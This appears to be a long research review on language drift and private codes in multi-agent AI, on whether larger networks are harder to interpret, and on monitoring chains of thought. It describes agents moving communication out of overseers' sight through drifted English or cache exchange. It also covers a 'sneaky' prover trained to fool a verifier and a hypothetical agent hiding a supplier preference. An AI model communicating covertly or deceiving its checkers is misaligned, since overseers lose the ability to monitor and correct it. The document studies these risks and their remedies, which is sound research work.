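Harder training tasks produced more useful codes. Agents trained with 64 candidates picked the right photograph out of 1,024 about 87% of the time, compared with 96% for agents trained with 1,024. On photographs of faces, codes from harder training were also easier for new listeners to learn: with the same amount of practice, they reached 84% accuracy on codes from the hardest training and 56% on codes from the easiest.

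Larger populations helped much less. On the face photographs, single pairs averaged 89.0%, populations of 10 pairs 91.1% and populations of 50 pairs 90.7%. On a broader collection of photographs, the larger populations did slightly worse than single pairs. Having speakers imitate the most successful speaker in a group worked better than adding agents. The weak effect of population size was surprising because larger human groups tend to develop more systematic languages. *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* (2022) suggests a reason for the difference. Population size alone had no effect when all the agents were alike, while differences between agents strongly affected the code.

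Scale did not clearly make the codes more like human language. Human language tends to describe similar things in similar ways, but the codes did not consistently do this more as the task got harder. The codes also stayed specialised. Agents trained on the broad collection scored 96% on new photographs of the same kind but only 37% on faces. Two pairs of agents whose scores on the broad collection differed by less than a quarter of a point scored 28% and 68% on faces, so they had probably learned quite different codes. The new listeners that learned the codes were neural networks, so their success doesn't show that people could have learned the codes.

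### Facebook's negotiating agents

Agents that begin with human language can drift away from it. In *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), researchers at Facebook and the Georgia Institute of Technology trained agents to negotiate over how to divide books, hats and balls. Each agent valued the items differently and couldn't see the other's values. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then trained with reinforcement learning.

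When both agents kept learning during this practice, they diverged from human language. The researchers therefore trained only one agent and kept its partner fixed. After every four reinforcement learning updates, they also trained the agent on the human dialogues for one update. With these precautions, the agent predicted human messages almost as well as before, and its perplexity on them rose from 5.5 to 5.9.

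Practice raised the agent's average score against the fixed partner from 5.4 to 7.1 out of 10, but its score against people fell from 4.7 to 4.3, mainly because fewer negotiations ended in a deal. The drop against people may have had more to do with hard bargaining than with language.

Facebook's agents did drift away from human language. One wrote "i i can i i i everything else", which meant that it would take three items and leave the rest, according to Kahn's *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (2026). The researchers changed the set-up because they wanted agents that could negotiate with people, and they continued the research. The experiment became famous because newspapers reported that Facebook had shut the agents down in alarm after they invented a secret language. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017)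 rejected this story at the time, and Kahn also rejects it.

### How English changes between agents

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) measures drift directly with a translation game. The first agent translates a French sentence into English, and the second translates that English into German. Both agents learned to translate before the game. The first agent's reward depends only on the probability the second agent assigns to the correct German translation, so nothing rewards the first agent for writing good English.

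The researchers scored translations with BLEU, which measures how closely a text matches a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Training raised the German score from 16.3 to 24.5, while the English score fell from 27.2 to 12.4. For a sentence about an old man in a black jacket, the first agent wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" several times, but the second agent still produced the German word for "man". In one run, the first agent used "punk" for "child" in 15 of 35 sentences, although nothing in the training data connected the two words.

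Most of the improvement required no drift. When the researchers froze the first agent and trained only the second, they achieved about three quarters of the full gain, raising the German score to 22.4. The rest came from letting the first agent change its messages to suit its partner.

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, distinguish three kinds of drift:

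- **Structural drift** is a loss of grammar or fluency, as when "is it a cat?" becomes "is cat?"
- **Semantic drift** is a change in what words mean, as when "punk" comes to mean "child".
- **Pragmatic drift** occurs when a partner takes more from a message than an ordinary reader would.

Pragmatic drift is the hardest kind to notice because the message can be both fluent and true. In Lazaridou and colleagues' game, a speaker described one of two pictures and a listener had to choose the right one. In one case the speaker wrote that Mike had a hat, which was true in both pictures. A person could only guess which picture was meant, but the listener, which had trained with the speaker, chose correctly. The two agents had apparently learned to use the sentence to convey something else, perhaps the colour of the hat.

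The researchers then limited the speaker to captions that people had written. When training changed only how the speaker chose a caption, the trained listener was right 88% of the time and people were right 92% of the time. When training also changed how both agents processed the pictures, the trained listener improved to 96% and people fell to 88%. The captions were still human sentences, but their meaning for the agents had moved away from their meaning for people.

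### Keeping agents close to human language

A common remedy is the same kind of penalty that many developers use when they train reasoning models:

objective = task reward − β × distance from a human-language model

The human-language model is usually a copy of the agent from before the game or another model trained on human text. The distance is the average of log(p_agent / p_human) over the agent's messages.

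Suppose a speaker can use a private code that succeeds 95% of the time at a distance of 12, English adapted to the task that succeeds 80% of the time at a distance of 2, or its original English, which succeeds 70% of the time at a distance of 0. The objective for each is:

| Way of speaking | β = 0 | β = 0.03 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Private code | 0.95 | 0.59 | −0.25 |
| Adapted English | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
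| Original English | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Training favours the private code when there is no penalty and adapted English when β is moderate. A high β prevents drift but also stops the agent from getting better at the task. In this example, the useful range is 0.015 to 0.05, but a developer wouldn't know that range in advance.

Lazaridou and colleagues compared several speakers by testing them both with the listener they had trained with and with people. These were the success rates in per cent on the harder pairs of pictures, where guessing would give 50%:

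| How the speaker learned | With its trained listener | With people |
|---|---:|---:|
| Game only, from scratch | 98 | 50 |
| Human captions only | 77 | 78 |
| Captions, then game reward | 82 | 62 |
| The same, with a distance penalty | 79 | 69 |
| Captions, then learning only which sentence to choose | 83 | 86 |

The penalty restored some of people's understanding of the speaker, but they still understood it less well than one that had never played the game. The last method worked much better. The researchers froze the captioning model, had it write 20 sentences about the picture, and trained only the part of the speaker that chose between them. This let the speaker adapt to the task without changing how it wrote English.

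A penalty based on text alone can also miss changes in meaning. Lee and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a fluent sentence about democracy to mean "2 elephants and 1 lion", which a language model would not flag. They therefore also rewarded messages from which another model could identify the right picture. With a general language model and this reward, the English score recovered from 12.4 to 23.7 and the German score rose from 24.5 to 27.9.

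Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, avoid having to choose a penalty. They copy an agent, train the copy briefly on the task, and have it write a set of messages. The original agent then learns to imitate those messages for a limited number of steps, and the process repeats. Because the agent learns regular patterns more easily than strange ones, limiting the imitation prevents much of the copy's drift from being passed on.

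On the French, English and German game, ordinary training raised the German score by 11.3 points and lowered the English score by 10.2. The new method raised the German score by 12.6 points without lowering the English score. When the researchers returned to ordinary training partway through, the English score soon fell sharply, because the pressure to drift was still there.

Lu and colleagues also tested mixing practice with imitation of human translations. The agents' language still drifted when imitation had a low weight. A high weight stopped the drift, but the German score was 3.6 points lower than with their own method. Their follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), found that mixing could collapse late in training and that their earlier method of repeated copying left agents worse at predicting human text.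 Combining the two methods reduced both problems.

Sullivan and Koller (2026) proved in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that any fixed limit on a model's distance from human language also limits the reward it can reach. This seems to rule out a perfect remedy for drift, but their distance covers a model's answers as well as its reasoning. A model that is right more often than people therefore counts as having drifted, even if it writes clear English. They reply that if a model gives a correct answer after reasoning that would lead a person to a wrong one, the meaning of the reasoning must have changed. They are right about that case, but a model could also write better reasoning that people would understand but rarely think of themselves.

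The proof also doesn't show how much reward agents lose under a given limit. In both translation studies, the agents with the best remedies kept more of their English and did better at the task than agents with none. Some drift may therefore be a side effect of poor training, with no benefit to the agents.

### Do language-model agents develop shorthand?

The agents in these experiments developed shorthand, but that is weak evidence about large language models. The agents were small recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, and most had learned from little human text. A modern model starts with a much stronger tendency to use words as people do, though longer training could still weaken it. Sullivan and Koller found drift in individual language models that they trained with reinforcement learning on new reasoning tasks. Separate training runs that began with the same model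 and data drifted in different ways. Models trained apart might therefore become harder for each other to interpret, while training models together would favor language they can all interpret.

In early 2026, deployed agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI, appeared to call for private channels and a secret language. Kahn points out that, unlike the Facebook agents, these models were no longer in training, so success on the site could not gradually change their language. They were probably imitating science fiction and human forum posts. An investigator examined three of the most widely shared screenshots, linked two to people marketing messaging apps, and found that the third showed a post that did not exist.

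Models with fixed weights can still adopt a shorthand within one conversation, because each message becomes part of what they read next. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2026 study in which researchers used prompts alone to compress text until people couldn't read it, though language models understood it almost as well as before. The researchers asked for this compression, so the study is evidence that models can use such text, but not that they tend to.

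Some current models also use a mild shorthand with their users. Sullivan and Koller quote a sentence in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. Most programmers could work this out. The example doesn't show that the style developed through conversation with other agents.

Dhruv Batra, who worked on the Facebook experiment, told Kahn that future agents might learn continuously as they interact with the world. Kahn thinks such agents could well develop private ways of communicating if they had to cooperate. The older experiments support this, since drift began when both partners learned from a shared reward. They also suggest precautions, such as keeping one partner fixed or regularly retraining the agents on human text.

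### Passing numbers instead of words

Engineers can also remove human language from agents' communication on purpose. As a transformer reads, each layer stores numbers about every token, which the model uses to process later tokens. These numbers make up the key-value cache, or KV cache. Normally, one agent reads some material and writes a message, and a second agent reads the message and builds its own cache. With cache exchange, the first agent passes its cache to the second, which continues from there without needing a written message.

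Researchers who have agents exchange internal states instead of text mostly want speed, but they also want to keep the detail that is lost when an agent puts its state into words. *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (2025) argues that natural language is appealing because people can interpret it, but may not be the best medium for models. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) trained a network to translate one model's cache into a form that another could use. This was about 3.1 to 5.4% more accurate than exchanging text and 2.5 times as fast on average.

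*Agent Primitives* (2026) describes a way for agents to share caches without a translator, which works only if they are copies of the same model. The method joins one agent's cache to another's at each layer and renumbers the positions so that they form one continuous sequence. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) handles agents that have read different things by passing a compressed summary of what the receiver doesn't already know. Its translator took up 13 megabytes, compared with 956 for the one in *Cache-to-Cache*, and communication was 8.5 times as fast as with text. By October, *Swarm Telepathy* (2026) had a method for passing caches between different families of models.

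A cache is far larger than the text it came from. In a model that stores 2,048 numbers per token in each of 60 layers, at 16 bits each, every token takes up about 2 million bits. Anyone with the same model and the same text could compute the same cache, so most of this is not new information. People therefore lose little when an agent passes on only the cache of a document they can also read. They lose more when the cache replaces a message in which the agent would have written its conclusions, because a monitor would then see the original document and the second agent's output but no readable record of what the first agent passed to the second.

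*Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of this research, classifies 18 main methods by what the agents exchange, such as caches or the activations of a single layer. People designed these codes, so they aren't evidence that agents abandon English when left to themselves. But they could be harder to monitor than drifted English, which often keeps some recognisable words that a cache lacks. Developers also have an immediate reason to adopt these methods, since they make systems faster.

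### Does ability make drift worse?

Most of these studies varied the reward, the number of agents or the channel between them, rather than the agents' ability. Kottur and colleagues came closest to testing ability, with a game in which the code became more regular after they removed one agent's memory. An agent with more memory may have more room for complicated codes that only its partner can follow. But the researchers reduced the number of symbols at the same time, so memory may not have been the cause. The 2022 experiments with photographs used harder tasks, which is not the same as using more capable agents.

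Lazaridou and colleagues found some evidence in the other direction. When they replaced the captioning model's sentences with human-written captions, people's success rose from 81% to 93% with one kind of speaker and from 86% to 88% with another. The human captions stood in for a better language model, so agents that write better might also be easier to understand. In these tests, however, training could change only which sentence the speaker chose, not the sentences themselves.

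Greater capability could plausibly push large language models either toward or away from human language. More capable models have learned more about how people use words, but they may also pick up a partner's habits faster and read compressed text better. It is also unclear whether greater capability would lead models to use richer channels than text. *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* suggests that models might outgrow natural language as they take on harder tasks, but its method also helped small models, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on great ability.

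To test this directly, researchers could train pairs of small, medium and large models from one family on the same game, with the same reward and the same β. They would then replace one partner with a person or with a model that had not taken part in the training. If the newcomer fell further behind the original partner as the models grew, greater ability would be making drift worse. The test would be easy to repeat with a model as the newcomer, and Lazaridou and colleagues found that a fixed listener's success was a good predictor of people's success.

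## Do larger networks become harder to read from the inside?

Larger networks seem to hold more concepts, so researchers need bigger catalogues to describe them. It is less clear whether the individual concepts become harder to recognise. A large test with human participants found that image-recognition networks get no easier to interpret as they grow. Larger language models, however, share more of their concepts between languages. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, lists as an open question whether features specialise in larger models or computations spread out. The answer matters more as models write down less of their reasoning.

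### Five features in two dimensions

The list of activations for one token at one layer defines an arrow in a space with one dimension per activation. A feature is a direction in that space that corresponds to one concept or property. The further the arrow extends in that direction, the more active the feature is. In early word models, researchers could take the numbers for "king", subtract those for "man", add those for "woman" and get numbers close to those for "queen", which suggested that one direction stood for gender.

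Neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things, which makes a network harder to read than if every feature had its own neuron. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, explained these mixed responses with superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, causing some interference between them. They trained tiny networks to squeeze a list of feature values into fewer numbers and then recover the original list.

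One of these networks had two dimensions to represent five features. When the features were active nearly all the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, and dropped the rest. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, it kept four, in opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

To read a feature, the network measures how far the arrow extends in that feature's direction. For an arrow of length 1, this is the cosine of the angle between them. Neighbouring corners of the pentagon are 72° apart, so when only feature 1 is active, its two neighbours read cos 72° ≈ 0.31 even though they are absent:

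| Active features | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 only | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When only feature 1 is active, the network can easily clean up the readings by subtracting 0.31 from each and setting any negative result to zero, which leaves only feature 1. But when features 1 and 3 are active together, their arrows add up to one that points at feature 2. The same steps then leave only feature 2, even though it is inactive.

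This confusion is tolerable if features are rarely active together. If each of the five is independently active 10% of the time, two or more coincide in about a fifth of the cases where any are active. If each is active 1% of the time, that falls to about a fiftieth. Most concepts in language are rarer still. Very few words in ordinary text relate to Martin Luther King, for example. A network can therefore gain more from storing an extra feature than it loses from occasional confusion.

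Superposition makes a network harder to read neuron by neuron. A neuron measures one axis of the space, and any axis through the pentagon picks up several features at once, so no single label fits the neuron. Each feature still has a definite direction, so a hidden feature isn't necessarily vague.

### Room for millions of directions

An n-dimensional space has room for only n directions at exact right angles to each other. If the angles can be slightly off, the number of directions grows exponentially with n. The overlap between two random directions is a sum of n small products, some positive and some negative, that mostly cancel. The total is typically about 1/√n, or 0.03 in 1,000 dimensions.

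In n dimensions, the chance that two random directions overlap by more than some limit ε is at most 2e^(−nε²/2). N directions form about N²/2 pairs, so N can reach roughly e^(nε²/4) before any pair is likely to exceed the limit. Doubling n squares this number, so with a limit of 0.2, it rises from about 22,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions to about 485 million in 2,000.

Trained networks may use far less of this room. In Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, doubling the number of dimensions only doubled the number of features learned. Even when each pair of features is nearly perpendicular, the small overlaps add up when several features are active. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear which of their findings carry over to real networks.

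### Do wider models pack features more tightly?

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) looked for superposition in real language models and related it to their size. They began with toy networks in which all the features shared the available space. The average squared overlap between two well-represented features fell in proportion to 1/m, where m is the network's width (the number of dimensions it uses for each token). The network's error fell at the same rate.

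They then examined four families of open models, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the output head, the last part of the network, which turns activations into token probabilities. The squared overlaps again fell roughly as 1/m. The part of the models' loss that depended on size fell as 1/m^0.91, close to the predicted 1/m. This suggests that larger models predict text better partly because their features interfere less.

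On this measure, larger models are less crowded. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50 tokens per dimension in a model 1,000 wide, but only about 6 in a model 8,000 wide. However, the number of concepts a model represents probably grows with its width, even if its vocabulary doesn't. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the measurements support a particular interpretation of the output head but don't identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network.

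The overlaps also reveal almost nothing about how many features a network holds. If ν directions are spread as evenly as possible through m dimensions, their squared overlap is:

κ² = (ν − m) / (m(ν − 1))

For a width of 1,000, this is 0.0009 with 10,000 features and 0.0010 with a million, so a hundredfold rise in feature density would barely change the overlaps.

The total interference in a network depends more on how many features are active at once. If k features of equal strength are active in m dimensions, their combined squared interference with any other feature is about k/m. For 300 active features in 1,000 dimensions, that is 0.3. A model eight times as wide with eight times as many active features would have the same interference. Liu and colleagues' measurements therefore show that any two features interfere less in wider models, but not how many features are active at once.

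### Building a dictionary of features

When features overlap, researchers have to find their directions before they can label them. The best-known tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network that describes a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It works as follows:

1. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record its activations x at one layer.
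2. The autoencoder's encoder computes a value f_i for each candidate feature, of which there may be millions, and sets negative values to zero.
3. The decoder multiplies each value by that feature's direction d_i and adds up the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of the original activations.
4. Training adjusts both parts to make the reconstruction accurate while using few features.
5. Researchers read the passages that activate a feature most strongly, give it a label, and test whether the label fits.

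A common objective for the training is to minimise:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ f_i‖d_i‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total activity of the features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, the autoencoder could use thousands of features at once and copy the activations without explaining anything. Suppose two features can rebuild some activations with an error of 4 and a total activity of 3, while twenty features reduce the error to 1 but have a total activity of 5. With λ = 1, the losses are 7 and 6, so training favours the twenty features. With λ = 5, the losses are 19 and 26, so training favours the two features.

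Researchers choose how many features an autoencoder's dictionary contains, so the dictionary isn't a copy of a fixed list in the network. This complicates any claim about how many features a larger model has.

### Millions of features, and still too few

In 2023 Anthropic had extracted features from a transformer with a single layer, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a large model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models at the time. They trained three dictionaries:

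| Dictionary size | Share never active in 10 million tokens | Features left | Features for San Francisco |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 million | 1 |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. Many features had clear meanings. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. When the researchers set this feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. Another responded to coding mistakes in three programming languages but not to spelling mistakes in English. Randomly chosen features were much easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons.

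The dictionaries were far from complete. Claude could list every London borough, but even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mostly on how often the concept appeared in the training text. A dictionary with 12 million working features had a 50% chance of including a concept that appeared slightly less than once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a dictionary would need about a billion working features to have a 50% chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

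A concept with no entry of its own may still be present in both the model and the reconstruction, because a combination of other features can represent it. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A reader who searches for a concept by name and finds nothing therefore can't conclude that the model isn't using it.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They replaced the activity penalty with a rule that keeps only the k most active features for each token, and reduced the share of unused features to 7%. They also compared models of different sizes that shared GPT-4's architecture and training set-up, and found that larger models needed more features to reach the same reconstruction error and that adding features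 reduced the error more slowly. This is the most direct evidence that larger models take more work to catalogue.

The compute needed to train a dictionary also grows faster than the number of features in it, because it is proportional to the number of features multiplied by the amount of training text. If the text has to grow in proportion to the number of features, as Templeton and colleagues suggest, ten times as many features would take about 100 times as much compute. Gao and colleagues found slower growth for GPT-4, with the amount of text rising as the number of features to the power of 0.65. At that rate, ten times as many features would take about 45 times as much compute, though Gao and colleagues expect the trend to break down eventually.

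The autoencoder's 16 million features still left out a lot of what GPT-4 was doing. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's real activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the reconstruction with deleting the activations altogether. Deleting them makes the predictions so poor that almost any reconstruction scores well on this measure.

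Gao and colleagues also found that many features' activations, especially in GPT-4, did not fit a single concept well. GPT-4's concepts may have been less clear than a smaller model's. The dictionary's 16 million entries may also have been too few, forcing several concepts to share an entry. The researchers thought that larger dictionaries and better methods might solve the problem. If so, the problem would have more to do with the number of concepts in GPT-4 than with their clarity.

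### Sparse autoencoders in 2026

Researchers still use sparse autoencoders widely, but many now judge them by their usefulness rather than by whether they reveal a network's true parts. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey from October, cites recent work that uses their features to steer a model's reasoning, choose training data and strengthen refusals. The June edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a series of informal research notes, calls sparse autoencoders a valuable tool and introduces a version that, judging by its name, averages over a whole turn of a conversation. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda describes how the interpretability team he leads at Google DeepMind has moved towards testing its methods on practical safety problems in current models.

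This shift is partly because it is hard to check whether a feature is real. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes how errors can reinforce each other when the choice of text biases the dictionary, people read too much into the features, and weak tests fail to rule out the resulting claims. A neat feature may be only a convenient way to divide up the activations, and researchers who fail to find one may have picked the wrong layer or too small a dictionary.

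A dictionary that is too small makes a large model look less clear than it is, while one with millions of entries can make it look clearer, because researchers have more chances to find impressive examples. Comparisons based on memorable features such as the Golden Gate Bridge are therefore not very informative.

### Are single units clearer in larger models?

Elhage and colleagues preferred to define a feature as a property that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to. On this definition, superposition might fade and neurons might become easier to label as networks grow. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this idea on nine image-recognition networks with 6.8 to 89 million parameters.

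For each unit (a neuron or a similar component), participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images activated it more. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units. They were right about 80% of the time for every network, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither larger networks nor larger training sets produced clearer units, and the newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. When the examples were artificial images designed to activate a unit, scores even tended to fall as the networks became more accurate.

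This is good evidence that growth alone won't give each concept its own neuron, at least at these sizes. But the networks were tiny compared with today's language models, and the test covered individual units, not the directions a sparse autoencoder looks for. Those directions could become much clearer in a larger network even if its neurons stay just as confusing.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 and scored how well the explanations predicted the neurons' activity. According to OpenAI's summary, scores rose when more capable models wrote the explanations, although GPT-4 still did worse than people. Changing the activation function of the network being explained also raised scores. How readable a neuron appears therefore depends on the reader and the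 network's design, as well as the network's size.

High scores can also be misleading. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the same explanations more strictly, checking whether each neuron responded to everything its explanation covered and nothing else, and whether it affected how the network used the concept. Even the explanations that GPT-4 was most confident about had high error rates, and the neurons they described had little or no such effect.

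The most encouraging evidence about size comes from multilingual models. Anthropic's 2025 article on research by Lindsey and colleagues reports that the same core features for smallness and oppositeness are active when Claude gives the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese. These features lead to a concept of largeness, which the model then translates into the language of the question. Larger models share a greater proportion of their features between languages, and the proportion in Claude 3.5 Haiku was more than twice that in a smaller model.

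*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) also found features for grammatical number, gender and tense that many languages shared, in two 8-billion-parameter models. When the researchers removed only those features, the accuracy of programs that identify grammatical properties from the activations fell to near chance in every language. The models evidently stored much of their grammar in the shared features.

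Sharing features across languages should make a larger model easier to catalogue, because one entry for largeness can replace dozens of language-specific ones. It may also make the features clearer, since a feature that responds to an idea in any language is closer to a human concept than one tied to particular words. But the features that languages share may be the ones people already find easiest to recognise. The finding is little evidence of what else a larger model has learned, which could include concepts that people have no words for.

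These studies measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. A network could have neurons that no one can label, shared features that anyone can recognise, and many rare features that no dictionary has captured. To test whether clarity changes with size, researchers could take one family of language models and enlarge the dictionary for each model until its reconstruction preserved the same share of the model's ability. They could then give people a test like Zimmermann and colleagues', using randomly chosen features instead of neurons. If scores fell as the models grew, the features themselves would be getting harder to understand, and larger dictionaries alone would not help.

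### Networks with most connections removed

Another option is to train networks that rely less on superposition. In an ordinary transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron connects to many others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained.

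The researchers then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without making its predictions worse than a set level. The part that remained was the circuit for that task. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

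The circuit for quotation marks has just 12 components and 9 connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. Later in the network, an attention head (a component that copies information between tokens) finds the opening mark and copies its type to the position where the string has to close.

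Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from every opening bracket. From this, the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting behavior on new inputs is much stronger evidence that researchers understand a circuit than giving it a plausible label.

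In this study, making a model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved its predictions and simplified its circuits. The wider network has fewer connections per neuron, so there is less need for one neuron to do several jobs. Making a network of fixed size sparser also simplified its circuits, but worsened its predictions.

The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues struggled to keep the circuits interpretable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect anyone to build a leading model this way, but they hope to study sparse models up to about the level of GPT-3, a 2020 model, and look for the same patterns in ordinary ones. In an early experiment, they linked a sparse model to an ordinary one and altered the sparse model's signal for the type of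 quotation mark. When they translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) explains a large share of the individual weights in sparse models but not in ordinary ones. The models were again small, and even Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture.

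These experiments suggest that larger networks don't have to be harder to read if training leaves each concept enough room and discourages unnecessary connections. Ordinary training doesn't do this, and commercial pressure may work against it. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers could make small models match larger ones by encouraging superposition. That would save money but pack more features into each dimension.

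### From features to a line of reasoning

A feature can reveal a step that a model hasn't written down. Templeton and colleagues had Claude complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. To answer Sacramento, Claude has to work out where he played and which state that is in. On problems like this, the researchers found active features for some of the intermediate steps they expected, though Claude hadn't written any of them.

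Changing a feature can show whether a step matters. In another test, Claude had to predict the output of a short program that multiplied 1 by 2, and it correctly answered 2. When the researchers artificially activated a feature for addition, Claude answered 3 and explained that the program returned the sum of its inputs. The feature clearly affected the calculation, and Claude's explanation matched the altered calculation even though it was wrong about the program.

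Finding an active feature is much weaker evidence of what produced an answer than changing the feature and observing the effect, because a concept can be present without affecting the answer. When Claude completed a sentence about how John felt after he had asked to be alone, some of the most active features only tracked the words "be" and "alone", while a feature for sadness mattered more to the answer. In Anthropic's May 2026 research notes, Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's connections to later parts of the network help predict whether changing it will alter the model's behaviour. A feature's label alone is therefore a poor guide to what the feature does. Templeton and colleagues likewise caution that a model with a feature for lying may represent the concept without lying.

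A list of features also lacks the order and connections that make a chain of reasoning readable. In the baker's problem, a reader might find that features for multiplication, subtraction and the number 45 were all active, without learning which result the model used in which step. A chain of 500 tokens in a 60-layer model, with 300 active features at each point, would produce 9 million activations. Researchers would have to trace how these affect each other, perhaps with help from AI systems that translate activations into text. If latent reasoning replaced the written chain, they would have no text to compare their findings with.

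Features could still reveal some things that a chain of thought leaves out. If the agent that secretly favours one supplier had a feature for that preference, someone who knew about the feature could monitor it regardless of what the agent wrote. But a preference for one company is a very rare concept, perhaps appearing in fewer than one in a billion tokens, and a dictionary is most likely to miss rare concepts.

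## Can training or better readers restore legibility?

Developers can train a model to write reasoning that people find easier to check, though the model lost some accuracy in the best-known experiment. A newer method, published in October 2026, repaired some of the damage that other kinds of training had done to models' reasoning. Better readers can also understand more of the same text. AI systems may eventually explain activations that people can't interpret without help, but people would then have to trust the explanation.

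Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), separate the writer's contribution from the reader's. The text limits how much even a perfect monitor can gain. Reading the chain of thought as well as the prompt can raise its accuracy by at most √(2I) over reading the prompt alone. Here I is how much information the chain gives about the property the monitor is looking for, measured with natural logarithms. If I is 0.02, the gain is at most 20 percentage points.

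Real monitors fall short of that limit for two reasons. They may misread the chain of thought and wrongly predict what the model will do, or predict the output correctly but misjudge it, for instance by accepting a plausible excuse for cheating. A better monitor can reduce both errors, but only the model writing the chain of thought can put more information into it.

### Writing for a weaker checker

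Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for right answers. It became more accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible. Paid reviewers had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. As the model's training went on, they became slower and less accurate, especially with questions the model couldn't reliably solve. OpenAI reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on the heavily trained model's solutions as on those from less heavily trained versions.

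The researchers then set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. In each round, the verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover is then instructed to be either helpful or sneaky. It is rewarded for convincing the verifier, with a correct solution if it is helpful or an incorrect one if it is sneaky. Both kinds of solution go into the verifier's training data for the next round.

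The reward depends on how a solution's score from the verifier compares with the average for that problem. A solution that scores above average earns the difference if it suits the prover's role and loses it otherwise. All other solutions get −1. With four invented solutions, the rewards would be:

| Solution | Score relative to average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
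| Correct and clear | +3 | 3 | −3 |
| Wrong but plausible | +2 | −2 | 2 |
| Correct but confusing | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Obviously wrong | −4 | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover gets no more reward for a correct but confusing solution than for an obviously wrong one, so it has to write solutions the verifier can follow.

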